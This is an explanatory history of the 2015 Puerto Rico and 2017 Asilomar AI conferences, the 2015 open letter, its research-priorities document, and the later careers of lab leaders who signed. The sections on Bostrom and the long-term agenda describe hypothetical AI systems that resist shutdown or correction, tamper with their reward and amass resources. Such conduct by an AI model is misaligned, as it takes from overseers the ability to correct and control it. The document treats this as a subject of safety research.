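# Future AI lab leaders at the 2015 Puerto Rico and 2017 Asilomar conferences, and what they signed

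## Who the signatories were and why the meetings were called

In January 2015 and January 2017, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a small American non-profit, invited AI researchers, company founders, economists, lawyers and philosophers to private conferences on the future of artificial intelligence. The first, in Puerto Rico, led to an open letter supporting research on making AI systems reliable and useful to society, and to a $10 million research programme that Elon Musk paid for. The second, at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast, led to the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 short statements of how people should develop and use AI.

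Anyone could sign the two documents, and thousands of people did. Five signatories have since had a large part in building the most capable AI systems: Musk, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever. Together they founded or co-founded DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. At the time of the Puerto Rico meeting, only DeepMind existed among these companies, and most AI researchers did not share the worry that prompted the invitation.

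### The worry, and why it was a fringe subject

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or labels photographs. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described how the first might lead to the second. Designing machines is a mental task, so a machine that did it better than any human could design a still better machine, which could then do the same. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and the mechanism is now usually called recursive self-improvement. An existential risk is a threat that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

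Until about 2014, few people who built AI systems considered its risks part of their job. Each of their programs did one narrow task, and funding had twice dried up after the field failed to deliver on large promises. Talk of runaway machines also sounded like science fiction, and the association had some basis, since Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay popularised the idea of a "technological singularity", was a novelist as well as a computer scientist. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), AI Magazine's reprint of the 2015 letter, acknowledges that AI had so far concentrated on "techniques that are neutral with respect to purpose", meaning that researchers improved the methods and left others to decide what to use them for. The few who did study the long-term risks mostly worked outside AI departments, at places such as the Machine Intelligence Research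 Institute in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute, part of Oxford's philosophy faculty.

The field's main professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had looked into the matter once. In 2008 its president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel met at Asilomar in February 2009. Its chairs reported that members were generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control over AI, but favoured more research on predicting and checking how complex systems behave. Despite this scepticism, the panel was useful to FLI because it showed that respected computer scientists could discuss the subject without embarrassment. The 2015 letter cited the panel, and Horvitz and Selman were the third and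 fourth people to sign.

The main change in 2014 was publicity. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, director of the Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which made the case for concern at book length. Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very capable system could pursue almost any aim, including a trivial or badly specified one. Whatever its aim, such a system would have reasons to keep itself running, acquire resources and prevent people from changing its instructions, since all of these help with nearly any aim. If an intelligence explosion also happened quickly, the designers might get only one attempt at specifying the goals correctly. Bostrom concluded that somebody should work out how to control such a system well before anybody could build one. The argument depends heavily on the transition being fast. A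 slow one would leave time to notice mistakes and fix them, and many AI researchers who rejected the conclusion did so because they expected progress to be slow.

Musk recommended the book to his followers that August and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that it was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December that full artificial intelligence could bring about the end of the human race. Neither man was an AI researcher, and their fame cut both ways. It made the subject news, but news of a kind that irritated many people in the field. Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, opened a report on the 2015 letter with a "sociopathic supercomputer", decades away,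 that could enslave mankind. There is no such machine in the letter, whose drafters wrote mainly about benefits and about research that could start straight away. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, spoke for many colleagues in 2015 when he compared fear of evil robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. (Ng nevertheless took part in the Asilomar conference two years later, on a panel about automation and work.)

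### The Future of Life Institute

Five people founded FLI in 2014: Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychology researcher at Boston University; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard; and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. None was an established AI researcher, although Krakovna had joined DeepMind by the second conference. They made up for this with their advisers, who according to *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) included Musk, Hawking and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

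Tallinn was the important early funder. According to a notice from CRASSH, a humanities research centre at the University of Cambridge, he paid for the Puerto Rico conference, which FLI organised with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, another Cambridge institute, which Tallinn had also co-founded. Musk was one of that centre's advisers too. Both men had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in January 2014. The members of this small circle were warning about AGI while some of them had a stake in building it. By 2017 there were more funders. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, FLI's page on the Asilomar conference, thanks Musk and Tallinn as sponsors alongside the investor Alexander Tamas, the Open Philanthropy Project (a large grant-making body) and a research centre on brains and machines.

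FLI said it held such meetings to help experts from industry and academia understand one another better. Blue and Hogan, who are critics of the enterprise, regard FLI as a vehicle for longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future from catastrophe should weigh heavily in what we do now. They read the conferences as a way of putting that view on the agenda. The founders' interests fit this reading, but the Puerto Rico guest list fits it only in part. Bostrom and several of his colleagues came, but so did the president of AAAI (Thomas Dietterich), the head of Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, and economists and lawyers with no known attachment to longtermism. If FLI wanted AI researchers to take the risks seriously, it needed to invite researchers their peers respected, and those people mostly had more immediate concerns.

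### The biologists' meeting of 1975

The choice of Asilomar for the second conference recalled an earlier biology meeting there, which scientists still cite as a case of researchers restraining themselves. GeekWire noted the shared venue in its January 2017 report on the principles. The AAAI panel had also chosen Asilomar because of its link to the biology meeting.

Blue and Hogan recount the history. In 1972 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues proposed to insert genetic material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium found in the human gut. Other scientists worried about what such hybrids might do outside the laboratory, and a first meeting on biohazards was held at Asilomar in January 1973. In 1974 a committee led by Berg published a letter calling for a halt to this kind of research, known as recombinant DNA research, until biologists understood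 the hazards better. Researchers complied, and Blue and Hogan describe this as the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a handful of lawyers and journalists, spent four days at Asilomar working out the conditions for lifting the moratorium. They recommended physical barriers around the experiments and biological measures to contain the altered organisms. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded.

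Berg later attributed the success to the scientists' narrow focus on plausible risks that technical experts could address. The backing of a public funder also helped, because laboratories that wanted its grants had to follow the rules. AI in 2015 fit neither condition well. Researchers disagreed about whether the gravest risk was real, nobody had an equivalent of the sealed laboratory, and a growing share of the money came from companies, which didn't need public grants.

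The precedent also had critics within biology. At a meeting in 2000 that included many of the original organisers, participants concluded that the Asilomar model no longer suited new technologies. They thought opinion on biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus, and that commercial interests in genetics had given scientists conflicts of interest that undermined their claim to govern themselves. The science policy scholar Ben Hurlbut has objected to the model on principle, arguing that the public should shape a technology through shared ideas of the common good, rather than leaving this solely to those who stand to profit from it. Blue and Hogan extend this objection to FLI. The concern about commercial interests applied to AI from the start, since Google had owned DeepMind for a year when the Puerto Rico conference began.

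### The five signatories

Two of the five, Hassabis and Legg, were running an AI laboratory before FLI held its first conference. They had founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, and their declared aim was to build AGI. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), the participant list for Puerto Rico, says that Hassabis "leads Google's general AI efforts". Legg's doctoral research had been on theoretical models of superintelligent machines. Sutskever attended as a Google research scientist working on neural networks. He left Google at the end of 2015 to help found OpenAI, with Altman and Musk as its co-chairs.

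| | January 2015 | January 2017 | Now | Attended | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Chief executive of SpaceX and Tesla | Same, and co-chair of OpenAI | Chief executive of SpaceX and Tesla; founder of xAI | Puerto Rico, Asilomar | 2015 letter, 2017 principles |
| Demis Hassabis | Head of DeepMind, within Google | Head of DeepMind | Chair of Google DeepMind; chief scientist of Alphabet | Puerto Rico, Asilomar | 2015 letter, 2017 principles |
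| Shane Legg | Co-founder and chief scientist of DeepMind | Same | Co-founder of Google DeepMind | Puerto Rico, Asilomar | 2015 letter, 2017 principles |
| Sam Altman | President of Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups | Same, and co-chair of OpenAI | Chief executive of OpenAI | Asilomar | 2017 principles |
| Ilya Sutskever | Research scientist at Google | Co-founder and research director of OpenAI | Co-founder of Safe Superintelligence | Puerto Rico, Asilomar | 2015 letter, 2017 principles |

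Several of these people have since changed posts. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later launched xAI, with the stated goals of understanding the universe and preventing human extinction (Fortune, 2023). Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence the same year. Most recently, Hassabis stepped down as CEO of Google DeepMind in August 2026, which Nolan (2026) describes as part of a larger restructuring after model delays and a run of prominent departures. The table gives his new titles as reported by Free Press Journal (2026); Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, now runs it.

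Altman's record differs from that of the other four. He does not appear on the participant list for Puerto Rico. AI Magazine printed the 2015 letter with the names of about a hundred early signatories, in the order they signed. Hassabis, Legg, Sutskever and Musk are on that list, but Altman is not. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time the magazine went to press, so he may have added his name later, but he was not part of the group that FLI first gathered. Yet in February 2015, a few weeks after the conference, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In January 2017, by then co-chair of OpenAI, he spoke at Asilomar on a panel about AI and law.

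FLI's list of signatories to the 2017 principles includes all five men. Future of Life Institute's *FLI August, 2018 Newsletter* (2018) also mentions Musk and Hassabis as signatories and reports that research leaders at Google DeepMind and OpenAI had endorsed the principles.

Two other guests later ran leading laboratories. Suleyman attended both conferences and signed the 2015 letter directly after Hassabis and Legg. He left Google in 2022 to co-found Inflection AI, and in 2024 became head of Microsoft's consumer AI division. Dario Amodei did not attend the Puerto Rico conference but came to Asilomar as an OpenAI researcher, where he sat on panels about what could go wrong with AGI and what technical research might prevent it. He co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and is its chief executive. It is unclear whether Amodei signed the principles. Neither the 2018 newsletter nor GeekWire's report names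 him, but each lists only a few signatories and omits Altman, who did sign.

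## The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called its first conference "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". It ran from the evening of Friday 2 January 2015 until lunch on Monday 5 January, at a resort in San Juan. It had 79 participants, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The official purpose was to find research that could increase the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. In a passage of his book *Life 3.0* that the study guide SuperSummary quotes, Tegmark, FLI's president, wrote that FLI wanted to move the discussion "from worrying to working". People would stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on projects they could start straight away.

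This was a sensible way to run a meeting of people who disagreed, because someone who expected superintelligence in twenty years and someone who thought it was centuries away could both support research on making AI systems do what their designers intend.

The meeting also cost little, considering what followed from it. FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, including about 5% (roughly $145,000) on conferences. Most of that went to this meeting, which Tallinn paid for.

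### Closed doors

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) admitted no journalists and did not publicise the conference until it was over. Participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which normally lets people repeat what they heard if they don't reveal who said it or who else attended. Under FLI's version, described in its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), nobody would share a person's talk or statements without that person's permission. This was stricter than the usual rule about repeating what people said, but it did not keep attendance secret, and FLI later published a participant list and a group photograph with names.

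The rule let professors and Google employees speculate about superintelligence without their remarks appearing in the press. It also means outsiders can check very little of what participants have since said about the meeting.

Most speakers had posted their talks by 11 January, according to *AI Conference* (Galef, 2015), a notice on FLI's website. FLI's programme names 17 speakers and links to slides for 13 of them. The four without slides are Hassabis, Musk and two law professors, Ryan Calo and David Vladeck. Of the five signatories, the programme lists only Hassabis and Musk as speakers, and there seems to be no detailed public account of what either said. Hassabis spoke about the prospects for human-level AI less than a year after selling his company to Google. When a reporter asked to interview him later that month, the company declined, according to Wired's *Artificial Intelligence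 Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds* (2015). The posted material also doesn't include the panel discussions or the reports from the small groups that met on the beach after lunch on Saturday and Sunday.

### DeepMind among the hosts

The scientific organising committee had eleven members. Three of them, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, were the founders of DeepMind, and a fourth, Peter Norvig, was Google's director of research. The others were Tegmark, Horvitz of Microsoft, the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson and four academic computer scientists (Russell, Selman, Francesca Rossi and Murray Shanahan).

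It is unclear how much the committee did. Neither Norvig nor Horvitz is on the participant list or in the group photograph, so some members may have contributed little beyond their names. But all three DeepMind founders came, and two of them had parts in the programme. They already took the subject seriously. When they sold DeepMind, Hassabis and Suleyman had made Google agree to an independent ethics board for its AI work, according to *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a tianpan.co blog summary of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis.

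At least eleven people on the Future of Life Institute's participant list worked at Google or DeepMind. They included research scientists such as Sutskever, staff from public policy and communications, and Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, who sat on the panel about law. The list has nobody from Facebook, Microsoft or Baidu, which were competing with Google for the same researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known pioneers of the neural network methods behind the boom, are not on it either. It does include several graduate students who later became prominent in AI safety, among them Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans.

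### When might human-level AI arrive?

On Saturday morning, four speakers introduced the conference's themes: law, economics, the route to human-level AI, and the long-term future. Each theme then had its own session, usually three hours long, with a few 20-minute talks followed by a panel. Two of the sessions dealt with fairly ordinary policy questions. On Saturday afternoon, economists discussed how to gain from automation without harming workers too much. The Monday morning session covered law and ethics. The organisers wrote in the programme that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States, the manufacturers could expect 16,000 lawsuits rather than thanks.

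Sunday was devoted to AGI. The speakers at the morning session, "Creating human-level AI: how and when?", were Hassabis, Dileep George of the start-up Vicarious, and Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon. Rossi and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it for success), were on the panel. The organisers asked whether human-level AI would happen, when, and whether it would come from ordinary engineering, whole brain emulation (a working copy of a brain in software) or some other method. They told speakers to save questions about whether the machines would have goals, or what would happen once they existed, for the afternoon, so a researcher could discuss whether AGI was feasible without taking a position on whether it was dangerous.

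According to an explainer carried by Pressenza, most AI researchers at the conference guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060. The explainer gives neither a count nor the wording of the question, and people who accept an invitation to such a meeting probably take AGI more seriously than their colleagues do. Even so, 2060 was 45 years away. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and took part in the conference, wrote in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that most experts put human-level AI at least decades away, and possibly centuries. The case for starting safety research early was that it might itself take decades.

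### "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

The session on the intelligence explosion began at four o'clock on Sunday afternoon. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave the talks. Legg joined the panel with Shanahan, Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who had founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had been writing about the dangers of superintelligence for more than a decade. The questions on the programme were what outcomes were likely if an intelligence explosion happened, what people could do now to make a good outcome more probable, whether anyone could contain a superintelligence, and whether "friendly AI" was possible. Yudkowsky used that term for a superintelligence whose goals are reliably good for people.

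The panel's line-up leaned towards "science", despite the question mark in the title. Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk, Vinge and Yudkowsky had all publicly predicted superintelligence or warned about it, and Legg had written a doctoral thesis on it. Selman came closest to representing the doubters, having co-chaired the AAAI panel whose members were mostly sceptical. The economist Robin Hanson, who had argued at length with Yudkowsky in 2008 over whether a single AI project could suddenly outrun the rest of the world, was also in San Juan that weekend, but he had been on Saturday's panel about the economy. There may have been plenty of dissent from the audience, but the rules would have kept it private.

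Tallinn's talk is the best documented of the four. Wired reported that he had introduced himself to Hassabis at an AI conference in 2011. In San Juan he described a lunch at which Hassabis showed him a program that had learned to play *Breakout*, an arcade game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. It played far better than Tallinn expected. As a technologist he admired it, but he also thought he was watching "a toy model of how an AI disaster would begin". The program was harmless, but Tallinn was alarmed that an ability nobody had anticipated had appeared so suddenly. He was an investor in Hassabis's company, whose founders had helped to organise the conference.

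The only detail Wired gave about Musk's talk was that he discussed an intelligence explosion. The reporter thought it remarkable that someone so famous was speaking at a conference on AI ethics, since the subject had long been left to obscure academics.

### What participants remembered

Nate Soares, then a research fellow at MIRI, gave the fullest description of the mood in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015). He recalled getting off the plane ready to answer people who denied that superintelligent machines posed a serious risk. Instead he met "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead", along with a wish to work on them together. This is one man's memory, and he published it the day before MIRI opened its summer fundraiser. The consensus he described is also vague, since a person could agree with it while thinking mostly of self-driving cars and lost jobs, and still reject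 everything Yudkowsky said about superintelligence.

Two other participants who spoke to Wired were thinking about nearer-term problems. Selman said that computer vision and speech recognition were starting to work, which made it more urgent to look at the issue. Shanahan, who had just finished a book on the technological singularity, stressed the effects AI would have on society within a few years. In Tegmark's book, according to SuperSummary, the climax of the weekend was the announcement that Musk would fund a research programme.

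Soares and Tegmark each led or worked for an organisation that gained from the meeting's success. Accounts by participants who left unconvinced are much harder to find.

### Did the meeting make AI safety respectable?

In its annual report, FLI credited the conference with helping to start AI safety's move into the mainstream, and cited a December 2015 Washington Post article that called 2015 the year this happened. In *2015*, FLI's review of the year, Conn (2015) wrote that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the conference, and that by its end "essentially everyone" there had signed the open letter. Soares called the conference the turning point.

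Better evidence comes from Open Philanthropy, which was still deciding what to think. It had begun to investigate the risks of advanced AI in 2014, and particularly wanted to know what mainstream computer scientists made of arguments like Bostrom's. When its staff learned of FLI's plans, they paused the investigation and sent Steinhardt and Howie Lempel to San Juan. Afterwards they called the conference "a major update". The letter had made it fairly clear to them that a wide range of experts saw real risks and thought useful research could begin. The staff already took catastrophic risks seriously, but they believed they now knew what the field thought. Open Philanthropy went on to help fund the research.

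Other signs followed within months. Russell spoke to about 500 people on the long-term future of AI at AAAI's annual conference in January. Later in the year, he and Selman became advisers to MIRI, which few established computer scientists would have done before. Sutskever, who had no listed role in the San Juan programme, spoke at an FLI dinner for the media in June. In December, FLI staff helped run a symposium on the effects of machine learning on society at NIPS, one of the field's main research conferences. The topics of one panel included long-term research priorities.

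FLI took too much credit for at least one of these events. Its annual report presents the first International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society, held at the AAAI conference, as a consequence of Puerto Rico and dates it to the spring. Conn's review puts the AAAI conference in January, only weeks after the San Juan meeting. Conferences choose their workshops months ahead, so AAAI must have approved this one in 2014.

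Interest in AI safety was already growing before the conference. According to MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016), the institute noticed the rise in 2014 and was planning to expand because of it. MIRI credited the further growth in 2015 to both Bostrom's book and the conference. Ó hÉigeartaigh attributed the timing mainly to progress in AI. Deep learning had produced rapid gains in areas where the field had been stuck, such as recognising images and speech, and questions that once seemed remote had begun to look practical. These trends would have continued without the conference, and more AI researchers would probably have taken up safety in the next few years anyway, though perhaps more slowly and with less money.

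The conference also left much of the field unconvinced that AI posed an existential threat, which was what had most worried FLI's founders. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, signed FLI's letter against autonomous weapons in July 2015. Two years later he told Discover magazine, in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, that Musk's obsession with AI as an existential threat was a distraction from its effects on jobs and weapons. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) reported that Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, thought Musk was being alarmist. The Puerto Rico conference seems to have made AI safety research respectable, but fear of superintelligence remained a minority position, and well-known researchers could still dismiss it in public without harming their reputations.

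The agreement about research did not extend to who should build AGI. In August 2015, according to tianpan.co, Musk hosted the first substantial meeting of Google's promised ethics board at SpaceX. Hassabis, Suleyman and Google co-founder Larry Page attended. Hassabis wanted a single cooperative effort to develop AGI, but the meeting ended without agreement. Page did not share Musk's fear of machines overtaking people, a disagreement that had already driven them apart. Musk, Altman and Sutskever were among the founders of OpenAI that December, but the only documented link between its founding and San Juan is that Musk and Sutskever had both been there. Altman had proposed a laboratory to Musk by email on 25 May because, he said, someone other than Google should get to advanced AI first.

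## The 2015 open letter and its research priorities

FLI published the letter on 11 January 2015, six days after its conference guests left San Juan. Stuart Russell drafted it and was the first to sign, according to his interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). It has four paragraphs and about 450 words, mostly about how well AI research was going.

The details are in the attached research priorities document, which runs to eight pages before its references. Russell wrote the first version with Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Hassabis is the only one of the five signatories they thanked for comments.

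### Four paragraphs

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* opens with a short history of AI research. For about twenty years, researchers had concentrated on building "intelligent agents", systems that perceive their surroundings and act in them. Shared statistical methods, more data and faster computers had brought successes in speech recognition, translation, image classification and self-driving vehicles.

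In the second paragraph, the signatories wrote that once a technique is good enough to sell, even small improvements are worth large sums, which attracts more investment in research. They therefore expected AI to affect society more and more. They thought the benefits could be huge, and that ending disease and poverty was "not unfathomable". The paragraph ends with a call for research on how to gain these benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls", which is the letter's only reference to harm and doesn't name any specific pitfalls.

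In the third paragraph, the signatories recommended "expanded research" to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They thought this would take economists, lawyers, philosophers and computer security specialists as well as AI researchers. They ended the letter by calling the research important and timely and saying that people could start on it immediately.

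The letter doesn't mention extinction, superintelligence or AGI, although fear of these had led FLI's founders to call the meeting. It also doesn't mention companies or propose any limit on development, such as a pause or a test that a system must pass before release. The signatories recommended more research without specifying who should do it, who should pay for it or how much would be enough. They wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do," which places the requirement on the systems rather than on the people who build them. "We" could mean the customer, the manufacturer or humanity, and these may want different things.

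### Work for economists and lawyers

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the document by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark attached to the letter, sets out two agendas. The short-term agenda covers economics, law and ethics, and computer science. The long-term agenda covers what researchers would need to know if someone built AI that surpassed people at most mental tasks.

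The economic questions included which jobs machines would take over first, whose wages would suffer, and whether retraining, apprenticeships or a basic income would help. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" noted that unemployment is not the same as leisure, since it often brings unhappiness and isolation. It suggested studying groups that have lived without needing to work, such as ancient aristocrats and many citizens of present-day Qatar.

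"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also included practical legal and ethical questions, such as who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, how the car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain and expensive property damage, and whether autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law. It listed criteria for judging AI policies, including whether a policy could be enforced, whether compliance could be checked, and whether it would avoid stifling useful technology, but it did not recommend a policy.

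### One car and four problems

The authors divided the computer science into verification, validity, security and control. A self-driving car can illustrate all four.

Verification means proving that a system has certain formally stated properties. It addresses the question "Did I build the system right?" The proof shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. For example, a car that travels at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react, and then slows at a rate of at least *a* will stop within *vt* + *v*²/2*a*. If its sensors detect every stationary obstacle at distance *d*, and its software always keeps the stopping distance below *d*, the car will never hit one. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 + 25 = 35 metres to stop, so sensors with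 a range of 40 metres are enough.

Engineers could already prove such things about some ordinary software, including seL4, the core of an operating system. AI is harder to verify because its designers only partly know the environment it will operate in, and some of its behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. For the trained parts, the available guarantees are statistical, stating that with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is below ε. These guarantees generally assume that a self-driving car, for example, will meet the same mix of situations as in training, and they can require an impractical amount of data. Even for a finished car that has stopped learning, it would take about 300 million miles of driving without a fatal failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate of such failures is below one per 100 million miles.

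Validity is about whether a system that meets its formal requirements also avoids unwanted behaviour, or "Did I build the right system?" A car that has been proved to meet its requirements can still be dangerous if the proof's assumptions are false. On ice, its braking might fall to 2 metres per second squared, and it would then need 110 metres to stop. The requirements may also be wrong. A car whose only requirement is never to hit anything can comply by staying parked. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and keeps emptying its bin onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. No proof can rule out mistakes in the requirements, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to compare them with.

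In *Rise of Concerns About AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) gave the example of a self-driving car that drives at 125 miles an hour because its passenger asked it to get to the airport as quickly as possible. They thought many of the frightening stories about superintelligence were variations on this mistake of taking a request too literally.

Security means preventing unauthorised people from deliberately manipulating the system. An attacker might break into the car's braking software, or tamper with the training data so that the car ignores certain signs. Verification is only a partial defence, because a proof that assumes the sensors are accurate gives no protection once somebody feeds them false readings.

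Control means that people can still intervene once a system is running: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" describes automated vehicles as a good place to study how a machine should hand over to a person. A passenger who has been reading for an hour doesn't know what is in the next lane. Dietterich and Horvitz noted that misunderstandings when pilots took over from autopilots had contributed to airline accidents. Control is also the fallback when any of the other three goes wrong, so a faulty system is much more dangerous if people can't correct it.

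### Systems that resist correction or rewrite themselves

The long-term agenda applies the same four headings to much more capable systems. To justify starting early, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" compares the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house probably won't burn down. It also cites Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The insurance comparison supports spending something on safety research but not any particular amount, because nobody had figures for AI comparable to insurers' figures for house fires. The Rutherford example is also selective, since AI's history includes several confident predictions of success that failed.

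The main worry in the control section of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" was Bostrom's, that a capable system would resist correction. A car whose only goal is to reach the airport will fail if someone switches it off or changes its goal, so it has a reason to prevent this, even without fear of death or desire for freedom. "Research Priorities" called systems that don't behave this way "corrigible" and suggested that it might be possible to design a system's goals so that it would accept being shut down. One approach is to compensate the system for a shutdown, so that it expects the same score either way. This removes its reason to resist, but it also leaves the system with no reason to keep its off switch working.

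To keep such systems from amassing resources, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" suggested studying goals of limited scope, and systems that give much less weight to the distant future and so would gain less from accumulating resources patiently. It also proposed experiments with simple systems that amass resources.

The validity problem was how to give a system acceptable goals. Nobody could write down everything people care about, and even a literal translation of the law into a machine's goals would fail, because legislators assume that humans will interpret their laws sensibly. A capable system rewarded for good behaviour may learn to tamper with the reward. Russell told Quanta Magazine that it would be fairly easy to prove that DeepMind's Atari-playing program could never change its goal, because it could act only inside the game. A robot with an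 arm, however, might open the console and alter the score.

Russell favoured inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches what people do and works out what they are trying to achieve. A household robot that sees its owner grind and brew coffee beans every morning and then look happy should conclude that the owner values coffee. The method relies on people acting more or less rationally, and the robot would need some way to distinguish what they value from their bad habits.

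Self-improving systems were the hardest case for verification. Suppose a system builds a successor only if it can prove that the successor is safe. The successor will also act on proofs, so the first system has to show that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use equally powerful rules of proof, the first system must in effect prove that its own rules are reliable. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that this is impossible for any consistent set of rules that is powerful enough. In the simplest design, each generation could fully trust only successors with weaker rules than its own. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" left open whether there was a way around this.

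"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" proposed security research on "containers" that would limit what a potentially harmful system could do. It took no position on an intelligence explosion and quoted the AAAI panel's findings.

### From 70 signatures to 8,000

*Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) dated 11 January, reported over 70 signatories to the letter, including all three founders of DeepMind. Three days later, the University of Washington's *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015) put the number in the hundreds. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time AI Magazine reprinted the letter at the end of the year, and FLI's page now gives a total of over 8,000.

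These totals include non-experts. Anyone could sign online, and the journalist who wrote Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* did so. Signatories described themselves as students, artists, filmmakers and computer scientists. The early names are more informative. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio, who had not been in San Juan, are eleventh, twelfth and thirteenth on the list. FLI's list of prominent signatories also includes Jen-Hsun Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

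*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, as printed in AI Magazine, lists Hassabis sixth, Legg seventh, Sutskever twenty-fifth and Musk thirty-seventh among its signatories. The editor said the names appear in the order people signed, but they are grouped so neatly by rank and institution that somebody probably arranged at least the first batch. The exact positions therefore mean little.

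### The letter in the news

BBC News' headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was wrong because the signatories made no pledge and did not propose to rein in anything. The article summarised the letter fairly well, then moved on to Hawking's warning about the end of the human race. Statt, whose CNET headline was about protecting mankind from machines, also called the letter a pledge, in this case to keep AI from growing beyond human control. Gizmodo called it a "letter of warning" but assured readers that nobody was calling for a ban. The Gizmodo article said the signatories wanted "responsible oversight", which isn't in the letter either.

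In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a columnist called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair" and accused journalists of lying about it. Selman told the magazine that the letter was partly meant to calm fears about AI and draw attention to nearer-term problems. He said an AI takeover was one possible concern, but "not that big of a worry for us". Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written almost entirely about superintelligence.

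Musk then announced his $10 million for research and spoke of scenarios in which human civilisation never recovers. The columnist added a note admitting that the column had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence.

The reporters misdescribed the text, but they did not invent the worry behind it. FLI existed to reduce existential risks, its two most famous signatories had warned of catastrophe in the previous six months, and the attached document discussed machines that would avoid being switched off. FLI also seems to have accepted the publicity. Its announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), listed the BBC and CNET among its sample media coverage without correcting them.

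### Sceptics who signed

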